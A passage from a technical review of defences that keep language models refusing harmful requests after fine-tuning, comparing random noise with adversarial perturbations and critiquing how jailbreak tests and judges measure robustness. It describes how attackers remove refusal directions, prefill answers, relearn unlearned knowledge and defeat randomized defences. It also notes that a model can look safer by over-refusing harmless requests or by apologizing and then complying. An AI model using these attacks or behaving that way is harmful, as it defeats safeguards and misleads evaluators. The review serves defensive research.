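2. The program turns the gradients into perturbations, $\epsilon_l=\rho\,g_l/\|(g_1,\dots,g_L)\|_2$.
3. The model runs on the same batch again with $\epsilon_l$ added at each layer, and the weights move to make the refusals more likely.

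The denominator is the combined length of all the gradients, so $\rho$ limits the total length of the perturbation across all layers, and the most sensitive layers get the largest share. The search is a single full-length gradient step that doesn't target a harmful answer. On Llama-2-7B, it doubled the time per update from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds.

After this training, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, of which 90% came from the SST-2 sentiment task and 10% were harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of 500 new malicious requests that drew an answer which a moderation model marked as unsafe. For the noise control, they replaced the gradient perturbation with Gaussian noise:

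| Perturbation during refusal training | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 94.4% |
| Noise, variance 0.001 | 56.4 | 93.8% |
| Noise, variance 0.005 | 56.0 | 73.8% |
| Noise, variance 0.01 | 53.6 | 69.6% |
| Noise, variance 0.1 | 37.2 | 56.4% |
| Noise, variance 1 | 16.6 | 46.6% |
| Gradient, $\rho=1$ | 54.4 | 94.4% |
| Gradient, $\rho=2$ | 49.0 | 93.6% |
| Gradient, $\rho=5$ | 46.2 | 92.8% |
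| Gradient, $\rho=10$ | 44.2 | 89.0% |

With $\rho=2$, the gradient perturbation lowered the harmful score by about six points and cost less than a point of accuracy. Noise with a variance of 0.005 gave no protection and cost 20 points of accuracy. (Huang and colleagues write 0.2 for the gradient setting in this comparison, but the differences they report, 7 and 19.8 points, match their table's column for 2.)

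Noise with a variance of 1 has the lowest harmful score, but probably because the model gave few usable answers of any kind. It got 46.6% on the sentiment task, which has two possible answers, so guessing would get about 50%.

It is fairer to compare settings with similar accuracy. Noise with a variance of 0.001 gave 93.8% accuracy, almost the same as the gradient perturbation with $\rho=2$, but its harmful score was 7.4 points higher. Each score is based on 500 requests, so the difference is a little over two standard errors. The gradient perturbation's advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

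$\rho$ is the total length of the gradient perturbation, while the noise setting is a variance per number. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers that each output 4,096 numbers per token, or 131,072 in total. Over a 100-token example, noise with a variance of 0.001 has a length of about 114, which is 57 times the gradient perturbation's length of 2. A lack of length therefore does not explain why noise performed worse. To have the same typical first-order effect as $\rho=2$, the noise would need a variance of about 4, and the model stopped working at a much lower variance. This conversion assumes that the noise was added to the same layer outputs as the gradient perturbation. Huang and colleagues say only that they added it "to the model", and they cite earlier work that added noise to gradients.

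Part of Vaccine's advantage is unrelated to harmful fine-tuning. When the customer's data contained no harmful examples, the harmful score was 42.4 with Vaccine and 48.6 with plain refusal training, a gap of 6.2 points. The gap was 9.8 points with 5% harmful data, 7.0 with 10% and 3.4 with 20%. Vaccine seems mainly to have produced a model that handles new malicious requests more safely even without harmful fine-tuning. It also added resistance to harmful examples when they were few, but that resistance was gone when they made up 20% of the data.

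Another of Huang and colleagues' experiments casts some doubt on the reliability of the scores. To save time, they perturbed only some of the updates. Perturbing every update gave a harmful score of 50.4, one in 100 gave 51.0, one in 10,000 gave 53.2, and plain refusal training gave 59.2. Their training makes 50 passes over the data in batches of five, so perturbing one update in 10,000 means only one perturbed update per 1,000 training examples over the whole run. So few seem unlikely to account for a six-point improvement. Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation, especially as plain refusal training scored 55.2 in the main experiment.

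### Defences that simulate the attack

Vaccine imitates a change to the weights by changing activations. Booster, a later defence from the same group, changes the weights themselves. Let $f(w)$ be the loss on refusals and $h(w)$ the loss on harmful answers. Booster minimizes

$$f(w)+\lambda\Big[h(w)-h\Big(w-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\Big)\Big].$$

The term in brackets is the progress an attacker would make in one step of harmful fine-tuning, and the penalty favours weights from which that progress is small. Noise has no obvious place in this objective because a random step, on average, changes the harmful loss only through curvature, so it does not imitate an attacker who is making progress.

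Later methods have mostly refined the simulated attack. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), T-Vaccine needs less memory because it uses the size of harmful gradients to choose which layers to perturb. *Antibody* (2026) is designed to weaken the influence of gradients from harmful examples. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reuses one attack vector over several defence steps, whereas earlier methods construct a new one for each step, and uses the saved compute to simulate larger attacks. Vaccine and Booster can fail completely, according to the survey, if the perturbation or the simulated step is too large or too small.

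In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined Vaccine's activation perturbation and Booster's penalty in one update, which takes about four forward and backward passes. After harmful fine-tuning, the combination had the lowest harmful-content score from OpenAI's moderation model, 0.315, but Booster's penalty alone had the highest refusal rate, 50%. They used ten prompts and one training run per setting, so 50% means five refusals. They describe the trade-off as an observed pattern, not a statistically resolved effect.

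Random noise has also been tested as a repair after the attack. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) added Gaussian noise to the weights of a model that harmful fine-tuning had already damaged. The harmful score fell as the noise grew, but accuracy on the customer's task fell too, to 0.7% at the highest noise level. Vaccine's noise control failed in the same way, though it added noise at a different stage and in a different place. *Panacea* then replaced the noise with a perturbation along the gradient of the harmful loss, and trained the model during fine-tuning so that adding this perturbation at the end would raise that loss. This lowered the average harmful score by up to 21.2%, with task accuracy 0.4% higher than after standard refusal training. The gradient-based perturbation also uses a set of harmful examples, which plain noise does not need, so direction alone may not fully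 explain the difference.

### Noise for unlearned models

In unlearning, noise has been more useful against accidental failures than against attacks. An unlearned model can fail on a harmless question that happens to contain a forgotten term. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong answer in multiple-choice questions from MMLU with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology texts to be unlearned. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered 59.8% of these altered questions correctly. After one kind of unlearning, it answered 24.9% correctly, about the same as guessing among four options.

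"Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations" compares unlearning to planting a backdoor in a model. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), for example, pushes the model's activations on the forgotten texts towards a random vector and keeps its activations on other texts near their original values. The model learns to associate terms from the forgotten texts with scrambled activations, so a single such term can disrupt an unrelated answer.

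Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), works on the texts that the model should still handle normally. A frozen copy of the original model processes such a text, RNA adds Gaussian noise to the copy's activations at one layer, and the model in training has to match the result. RNA needs no extra passes. These are accuracies on the altered MMLU questions for four unlearning methods, with two ordinary regularizers for comparison:

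| Unlearning method | No addition | Weight decay | Dropout | RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 47.3% | 49.7% | 49.4% | 52.3% |
| NPO with KL | 29.4% | 24.8% | 30.5% | 48.0% |
| DPO with MSE | 24.9% | 30.1% | 27.8% | 56.0% |
| SimNPO with KL | 33.3% | 45.4% | 34.7% | 41.9% |

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the texts to be forgotten as rejected answers, and SimNPO is a simpler variant. KL and MSE are two ways to keep the model close to the original on other texts. On average, RNA recovered 66.3% of the lost accuracy for RMU and its relatives and 51.7% for the preference methods, and individual results ranged from 18.5% to 91.4%. Accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions hardly changed. The comparison with weight decay and dropout somewhat favours RNA, because Dang and colleagues reported the best of at least ten noise levels for each unlearning method but used a single setting each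 for weight decay and dropout.

It is less clear why RNA works. The noise goes into the target that the model has to match, and not into the model's own activations. For RMU the loss is a squared distance at the same layer, and with zero-mean noise $\delta$ it averages to

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z-(z_0+\delta)\|^2=\|z-z_0\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2,$$

where $z$ is the trained model's activation and $z_0$ the frozen copy's. The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so the average gradient is the same as without noise. The smoothing penalty that Bishop derived for noisy inputs does not arise here. Whatever RNA does for RMU must come from random fluctuation in the updates. In the preference methods the noise passes through the copy's later layers, so it can change the average target as well.

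The theory that Dang and colleagues offer assumes something else, namely that the finished model's own activations carry fresh noise of variance $\nu$ while it answers. Suppose that the forgotten term shifts the activations by noise of variance $\eta$, and let $r$ be the length of the loss gradient with the term divided by its length without it. Their theorem gives the probability that the noise cancels or reverses the term's effect on the loss as about

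$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\;\frac{1}{1+r}\right].$$

The probability rises with $\nu$ but never exceeds one half, which is a weak guarantee. At that limit, the noise outweighs the term's effect, and the loss is as likely to rise as to fall. The proof also mistakenly combines two independent sources of noise as $1+r$ instead of $\sqrt{1+r^2}$. With $\eta=\nu$ and $r=1$, the printed formula gives 35%, but the correct probability is 30%.

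Noise suits this problem better than it suits harmful fine-tuning, because nobody chooses the forgotten term to do damage. Dang and colleagues projected the shifts caused by the term onto the shifts' two main directions and found them roughly Gaussian and centred near zero. If the shifts resemble noise, there is less reason to search for a worst case, but the paper's comparison of regularizers can't confirm this because it didn't include a method that searches for one.

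RNA does not protect against someone trying to recover the forgotten knowledge. The noise-trained models relearned it faster than models unlearned without noise, and recovered more of it after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text. Dang and colleagues suggest this is because a smoother loss gives the attacker's training a cleaner signal. Results against an enhanced version of GCG were mixed on cybersecurity questions, but on biology questions the attacked model scored higher with RNA than without it for eight of the nine unlearning methods.

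### Random and worst-case weight changes under relearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, did compare noise with search against relearning. They also unlearned biology texts from Zephyr-7B, but perturbed the weights, and only in the part of the loss that makes the model forget. With $\ell_f$ for the forgetting loss and $\ell_r$ for the loss on everything else, the two objectives are

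$$\min_\theta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\big]+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) uses one gradient step to approximate the maximum loss near the current weights. Fan and colleagues use the term "randomized smoothing" for the version that averages the loss instead, but it involves no vote and no certificate, so it is noise training on the weights.

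Their measure is one minus the accuracy on dangerous-knowledge questions. Guessing among four answers gives 0.75, and the original model's 64.5% accuracy, as Dang and colleagues measured it, gives about 0.36. The scores below are for NPO alone and with each perturbation:

| Relearning attack | NPO | With noise | With SAM | Noise's share of SAM's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | – |
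| 20 examples, once | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 62% |
| 40 examples, once | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 60 examples, once | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 20 examples, twice | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 26% |
| 20 examples, three times | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 23% |

Noise protects fairly close to as well as SAM when the attacker trains on each example once, and matches it with 40 examples. When the attacker repeats the same 20 examples, noise provides only about a quarter of SAM's gain. The amount of training doesn't explain this, because SAM leads noise by 4 points when the attacker trains on 60 examples once and by 17 points when the attacker trains on 20 examples three times. SAM's extra protection seems to come mostly from stopping a few examples from restoring knowledge they don't contain, and an attacker with more varied examples gets past much of it.

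The comparison was fair to noise. Fan and colleagues tuned both perturbations over settings from 0.001 to 0.1. For SAM, the setting is the length of the whole perturbation. If for noise it is the standard deviation of the change to each weight, then equal settings have the same typical first-order effect on the loss, and even 0.001 over seven billion weights gives a perturbation of length about 84, thousands of times SAM's usual 0.01. General ability was also similar, with MMLU accuracy of 41% for noise and 42% for SAM. Noise needed three forward and backward passes on the forgetting loss per update, one for each random draw it averaged over, while SAM needed two.

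An enhanced GCG attack, which uses adversarial prompts, recovered a good deal of knowledge from the model trained with NPO alone but none from the models trained with noise or SAM. Random changes to the weights were enough to stop this attack, but because both methods stopped it completely, the test can't show which is stronger.

Fan and colleagues' weight noise slowed relearning, while RNA's noise sped it up. RNA adds its noise to targets for ordinary text and leaves the forgetting loss alone. In Fan and colleagues' method the model has to go on forgetting while its weights move, which is closer to what a relearning attack tests. SAM itself depends heavily on the unlearning method. When they combined it with RMU, the score after three passes over 20 examples rose only from 0.36 to 0.41. (Sheshadri and colleagues have also used targeted LAT to make unlearning more robust.)

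### How the defences hold up

Longer attacks weaken these defences, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) studies this effect. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Vaccine-trained model on data with 10% harmful examples, its harmful score rose with the number of steps, though more slowly than without the defence. In Huang and colleagues' own tests of Vaccine with 5% harmful data, the harmful score rose from 41.4 after fine-tuning on 500 examples to 55.4 after 2,500.

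An attacker who has the weights can do much more to a model than a customer of a fine-tuning service can. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials of different attack settings for each pairing of model and attack. They counted an attack only if it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. The strongest noise in Vaccine's control would have failed this check. Every model's StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The 21 models included versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained with LAT and ReFAT.

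Some attackers need no fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, bypassed two other defences of this type by deleting the refusal direction or prefilling the answer.

Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of such defences. It found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences resist several hundred. The relearning attacks in the comparison of noise with SAM used at most 60 examples, or 20 examples repeated three times, so SAM's advantage over noise may not hold against an attack of several hundred steps.

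## Tests that make noise and adversarial training look alike

In 2018, image classifiers trained with Gaussian noise and a simple penalty seemed almost as robust as adversarially trained ones, and took a fraction of the compute to train. Most of that apparent robustness soon disappeared when researchers tested the classifiers with stronger attacks. Researchers who test language models could make the same mistake of relying on weak attacks, and jailbreak tests have additional problems.

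### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed several logit penalties. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) penalizes differences between the logits for an image and for an adversarially perturbed copy, so it still requires a search for the perturbation. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits for two randomly chosen unperturbed images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. Neither of these requires a search, and Kannan and colleagues combined them with Gaussian noise on the training images.

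The researchers had included clean logit pairing only as a control for adversarial logit pairing (ALP), and its success surprised them. Under a PGD attack with full access to the weights, logit squeezing with noise kept 86.4% accuracy on MNIST digits, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training and about 25% for noise alone. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, clean logit pairing kept 39.1% and adversarial training 44.4%. On ImageNet, ALP kept 27.9% and adversarial training 3.9%.

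The ImageNet result was the first to be overturned. Kannan and colleagues had used at most ten attack steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran up to 1,000 steps against the released ALP model and cut its accuracy to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues replied that the 27.9% came from other, unreleased models, so the two figures are for different networks.

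Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the versions that use noise. They trained their own networks, tried many combinations of step size and number of steps, and restarted PGD from up to 10,000 random points per image. These are the accuracies before and after:

| Data and training | Standard PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|
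| MNIST, noise and clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, noise and logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noise and clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noise and logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing with noise beat adversarial training by 11 points under the standard attack but trailed it by five under the strongest one. All the CIFAR-10 figures are low, partly because the attack could change each pixel by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit. ALP, which pairs each image with a perturbation found by search, held up much better even without adversarial training, scoring 88.9% on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack.

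A year later, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, again proposed noise with a penalty as a replacement for adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 52.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training, and needed a quarter of the computation. They also tried label smoothing, which trains the network towards less certain answers. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was 0% with label smoothing alone, about 12% with noise alone, and 77% with both.

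When Shafahi and colleagues increased their attack from 20 steps to 1,000, the accuracy of one squeezed CIFAR-10 network fell from 49.7% to 40.9%, and they acknowledge that it was then less robust than the adversarially trained network. Nine restarts of the 20-step attack lowered accuracy by only about two points. But they report extra steps and extra restarts separately, while Mosbach and colleagues combined them and used far more restarts. A similar combined attack could therefore lower the network's accuracy well below 40.9%.

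### Gradient masking

Shafahi and colleagues explain their results with an estimate of how far each pixel must change before the network prefers a wrong class $j$ to the right class $y$:

$$\epsilon\approx\frac{z_y-z_j}{\|\nabla z_y-\nabla z_j\|_1},$$

where $z_y$ and $z_j$ are the two logits and the bottom line adds up the absolute differences between their gradients. Adversarial training shrinks the bottom line more than the top, and so does noise combined with either penalty. But gradients describe the network only very close to the image. A network can have small gradients there and still misclassify a point elsewhere within the budget.

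Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found many local maxima for the networks trained with logit pairing or squeezing. PGD climbs to the nearest maximum and stops, so on some images it succeeded only if it happened to start in the right place. Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, had found that PGD runs from different starting points on their image networks ended at similar losses.

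This problem is called gradient masking. Adversarial examples exist, but an attacker who follows the gradients doesn't find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They could not break ordinary adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

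According to Athalye and colleagues, gradient masking is likely if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, if adversarial examples made on another network work better than those made on the network itself, or if an attack with no size limit still fails. It is also likely if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient search misses. By that standard, Gu and colleagues' untargeted gradient direction was probably a weak attack, because it usually did worse than random noise.

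One of Shafahi and colleagues' networks, trained with noise and strong label smoothing, shows two of these signs. Its accuracy was 33.9% under 20-step PGD but only 2.0% under a one-step attack and about 10% under an attack prepared on another network. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in a CIFAR-10 network trained with label smoothing but no noise. That network's accuracy was 67.2% under a one-step attack and 74.8% under 20-step PGD. Twenty restarts from better-chosen starting points cut its accuracy under PGD to 0.15%, while an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 51.2% to 49.1%.

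Defences that use randomness when answering need a further precaution. A gradient computed from one random draw tells the attacker how to beat that draw, and the next draw will be different. The attacker should instead follow the average gradient,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)),$$

where $t$ is the random change that the defence makes to the input and $k$ is the number of draws. One defence resized and padded each image at random. Its developers had attacked it using a small fixed set of these patterns, and it kept 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns throughout the search and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

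An attacker facing SmoothLLM or Cheng and colleagues' masked vote should likewise score every candidate suffix on many random copies of the prompt. This isn't necessary for a model that was trained on noise but answers without it. Its gradients can still be a poor guide for GCG, though, so it is useful to test the model with PAIR as well, which doesn't use gradients. Xhonneux and colleagues' embedding-space adversarial training protected Mistral-7B much better against GCG than against PAIR. Gradient masking could cause such a gap in an adversarially trained model too, but so could a failure to generalize to reworded requests.

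### How jailbreak tests miss a difference

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small data sets, inconsistent methods and unreliable grading sometimes make it impossible to compare defences fairly. According to *SoK* (2025), an attack success rate depends on the decoding settings, the number of queries and the judge, as well as on the attack and defence.

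Fixed collections of old jailbreak prompts often produce false ties between noise and adversarial training. Training on refusal examples alone may be enough to block these prompts, which may be why Yu and colleagues' two versions of Gemma-7B tied on human-written ones. Suffixes that GCG optimized against the original model have the same weakness, because they test only whether an old attack still works, whereas an adaptive attack starts over on each finished model.

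A tie is also likely when attack success rates are close to zero. After Sheshadri and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct plain refusal training, direct requests never succeeded, so no perturbation could have improved that result. GCG's success rate was 3.9% without adversaries and 0.9% with them, but these are averages over three training runs, with standard errors of 1.2 and 0.2 points. A t-test that allows for unequal variances gives a p-value of about 0.13. A noise-trained model that scored between the two would be very hard to tell from either. PAIR's 11-point difference is clear even with three runs.

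Sampling one answer per request can hide a large difference between models. Suppose one model always complies with 4% of requests and never with the rest, while another has a 4% chance of complying with every request. Both score 4% on a single try. If each request gets 50 independent tries and one compliant answer is enough to count, the first still scores 4% and the second scores 87%. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) therefore recommends sampling several responses to each prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B-chat unmodified requests 50 times each at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful.

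That test also shows why the requests need checking. Some of the supposedly harmful ones were for tips on using adult dating apps or an explanation of how adult websites' subscription model works. Answering them is harmless but raises a model's attack success rate, so a model that over-refuses scores better on them without being safer.

Over-refusal can also lower attack success on harmful requests. If a noise-trained model complied with 7% of attacks, it could cut that to 4% by refusing 43% of all requests at random, without getting any better at recognizing harmful ones. It would match the attack success rate of an adversarially trained model that complied with 4% of attacks and still answered ordinary questions.

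A poorly tuned search can weaken adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues examined a defence that converts each pixel value into a row of bits, which removes the gradients. Its developers trained it adversarially using a substitute search that worked on the bits, and reported 80% accuracy under the same kind of attack. A better attack reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training without the conversion. Researchers can catch a failing search early by checking whether the perturbations it finds raise the training loss much more than random ones of equal length.

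### What an unreliable judge does to the comparison

Automatic judges make two kinds of error: they miss real successes and they flag harmless answers. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate, $t$ the share of successes that the judge catches and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues write the rate that an experimenter should expect to measure as

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

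If the judge makes errors at the same rates on two models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $t-f$, so errors make the gap look smaller. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, GPT-4 was the best of six judges and agreed with experts on 88% of 100 responses, about half of which were jailbreaks. If its error rate were the same on jailbreaks and other responses, $t$ would be 0.88 and $f$ would be 0.12. True attack success rates of 7% and 4% would then be measured as 17.3% and 15.0%, making a 43% reduction look like a 13% reduction.

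The judge's error rates can also differ between models. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two models each comply with exactly half of the attacks and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured compliance rates are 60% and 46%. The same could happen in a comparison of noise and adversarial training if one of them made the model's failed answers longer or less coherent.

Real judges vary widely in how many harmful answers they catch. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found that a dedicated classifier caught 97%, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. Adding one refusal sentence to the start of a harmful answer reversed between 39% and 88% of the chat models' verdicts. This is a serious problem for tests of refusal training, because a model that learns to apologize and then comply would seem safe.

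*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and finds them close to chance. The labels cover only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out most of the obvious refusals, so the four judges would probably do better on a full set of answers. The false alarms still matter because flagged answers count as successful attacks, and people rated only 1,437 of these answers, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The paper tests no adversarially trained models and warns that such defences may produce answers that are even harder to judge.

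The paper recommends multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. Precision falls as real successes become rarer, so it must be calculated separately for each model. In the GPT-4 example, it would be 36% for the model with a true success rate of 7% and 23% for the one with 4%. Using one shared value would make the second model look only 13% better. Multiplying by precision also ignores the successes the judge missed, but the experimenter can correct for this by dividing by $t$.

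### Tests that exaggerate the difference

A comparison can also unfairly favor adversarial training, most often because the experimenter tries only noise of the same length as the adversarial perturbation. Noise of that length may be too weak to change what the model learns.

Unequal computation is another reason. Most comparisons give each arm the same number of weight updates, but each adversarial update takes far more computation. Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST results suggest that more updates can help noise training. With noise and strong label smoothing, accuracy under PGD rose from 60.7% after 100,000 updates to 74.0% after 400,000 and 83.6% after two million. Gradient masking may account for some of that rise, and on CIFAR-10 a similar network got worse with longer training. A fair comparison should still give the noise arm equal computation, to use for more updates or for averaging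 several draws per update.

### A fair comparison

A fair experiment needs at least four arms with the same starting model, refusal examples and loss:

| Arm | Perturbation | What comparing it with adversarial training tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | None | Whether perturbations add anything to the examples |
| Noise matched by length | Random, as long as the searched one | Whether direction matters |
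| Noise matched by effect | Random, raising the refusal loss as much as the searched one | Whether stronger noise can replace the search |
| Adversarial training | Searched | – |

To match noise by effect, the experimenter increases $\sigma$ until the noise raises the average loss on refusals as much as the search does, and rechecks the match during training because the model changes. The model may stop working before the noise reaches that level, as it did in Huang and colleagues' Vaccine experiment. That failure would be good evidence that noise can't replace the search.

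Experimenters should sweep perturbation size, layer and learning rate equally thoroughly for each perturbed arm. Sheshadri and colleagues swept the perturbation budget in all their experiments, but they had no noise arm. Experimenters should choose settings on one set of attacks and report results on another. They should also compare models that score about the same on general knowledge and refuse about the same share of harmless requests.

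The final attacks should include GCG with several restarts, a gradient-free method such as PAIR, and prompts optimized against the other arms. Athalye and colleagues advise scoring each example by the most successful attack on it instead of averaging over attacks, so a model gets credit for a request only if it resists every attack. Testing only on the kind of noise used in training, as Gu and colleagues did in one test of their patch training, would favour the noise arm.

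*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) comes from a programme that uses paired evaluation, and it tries to separate changes in a system's robustness from changes caused by the testing process. A comparison of noise training and adversarial training should do the same by using the same requests, decoding settings, number of tries and judge for every arm. People should also label a sample of answers from each arm, including some that the judge marked as safe, without knowing which arm produced them.

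### How many requests and training runs

Suppose that the true attack success rates are 7% after noise training and 4% after adversarial training. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.07\times0.93+0.04\times0.96\big]}{(0.07-0.04)^2}\approx900$$

requests. The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. With 100 requests per arm, a common size for these tests, the power is only about 15%. Roughly one time in five, the noise-trained model would do at least as well as the adversarially trained one by luck alone. A paper that reported "no significant difference" from such a test would have shown very little.

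Tests need even more requests when the rates being compared are near zero. Detecting a fall from 40% to 20% takes about 80 requests per arm, but detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700. An unreliable judge also increases the number of requests needed. With the evenly balanced errors assumed for GPT-4, telling 7% from 4% would take about 4,100 requests per arm instead of 900.

Giving both models the same requests can considerably reduce the number needed, because the experimenter can look only at requests where the outcomes differ. About 260 requests would be enough if every request that broke the adversarially trained model also broke the noise-trained one, but using the same requests would save nothing if the two models failed independently.

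Testing on more requests doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between training runs. The standard error of 1.2 points in Sheshadri and colleagues' refusal-training result implies that individual runs varied by about two points. If both arms varied that much, detecting a three-point gap would take about nine runs per arm. With three runs per arm, an experimenter could reliably detect only gaps of about six points or more.

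## What these defences change inside the model

Attack success rates can show that perturbed training works, but they rarely show why. There are at least four possible explanations, and they differ on how well random noise should work. They also predict different changes in a model's activations, so researchers can test them by examining the activations of trained models. The ideal comparison is between an adversarially trained model and a noise control, which is an otherwise identical model trained with random noise. None of the experiments in this section had such a pair, so each finding has more than one possible cause.

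### Four explanations and their predictions

Training with perturbations may smooth the model around its training requests, so that a small change to the activations in any direction has little effect. Random noise should then work nearly as well as adversarial search, as long as the noise is large enough to raise the loss.

Training may instead block a few specific directions that lead from refusing to complying. Random noise should then fail unless it is very large, and noise that large may ruin the model before it works, as it did in Huang and colleagues' Vaccine experiment.

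A third possibility is that perturbations make the model learn more from each refusal example. Suppose the model already gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 99%. The gradient of the loss with respect to that word's logit then has a size of only 0.01. If a perturbation lowers the probability to 50%, the gradient grows 50-fold, to 0.5. On this account, the perturbation only restores a training signal that had faded, so refusal training without perturbations should work almost as well if it runs longer or uses harder requests.

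A model trained to refuse while something disturbs its usual cues may learn to base refusal on more features or layers. Any disturbance that affects those cues should help, whether it is random or found by an adversarial search. This fits Chen and colleagues' result that 64 varied directions protected a model better than one.

| Explanation | Refusal training alone | Noise | Expected change inside the model |
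|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Clearly worse than search | Nearly as good as search | Less sensitivity in every direction |
| Closing directions | Clearly worse | Poor unless very large | Less sensitivity in a few directions |
| Practice | Nearly as good | Nearly as good | The same changes as longer refusal training |
| Spreading | Clearly worse | Good if it disturbs the current cues | Refusal survives the loss of more features |

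More than one of these explanations may be true. To distinguish smoothing from closing directions, an experimenter could measure how much random and searched perturbations raise the refusal loss before and after training. Smoothing should reduce both increases by a similar proportion, while closing directions should mainly reduce the increase from searched perturbations.

### How many directions an attacker has to remove

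Someone who has a model's weights can suppress refusals by removing the refusal direction from its activations. Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026), in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, repeated this attack on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They removed one direction, looked for the next in the altered model, and continued until the model refused clearly fewer than 30% of 500 harmful requests. The last column gives over-refusal before the attack:

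| Training | Directions removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, three passes | 5 | 6.2% |
| ReFAT, one pass | 9 | 23.8% |
| ReFAT, three passes | 12 | 21.2% |

With three passes through the data, ordinary fine-tuning added one direction and ReFAT added eight. This suggests that ReFAT works more by spreading refusal across directions than by giving the model extra practice at refusing. An attack that used gradients to choose 16 directions at once gave a similar result. The untouched model refused 26.8% of harmful requests and the one-pass ReFAT model refused 75.8%, although the ReFAT model also refused 26.4% of harmless ones.

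The comparison puts the practice explanation at a disadvantage, though. The training responses were the original model's own, so the fine-tuned model was practising refusals it already gave. Its loss was probably low from the start, which left it little to learn. ReFAT used the same responses but made them harder to produce. Over-refusal may also account for some of the extra directions, because the refusal rate has to fall further to drop below 30% in a model that refuses more readily.

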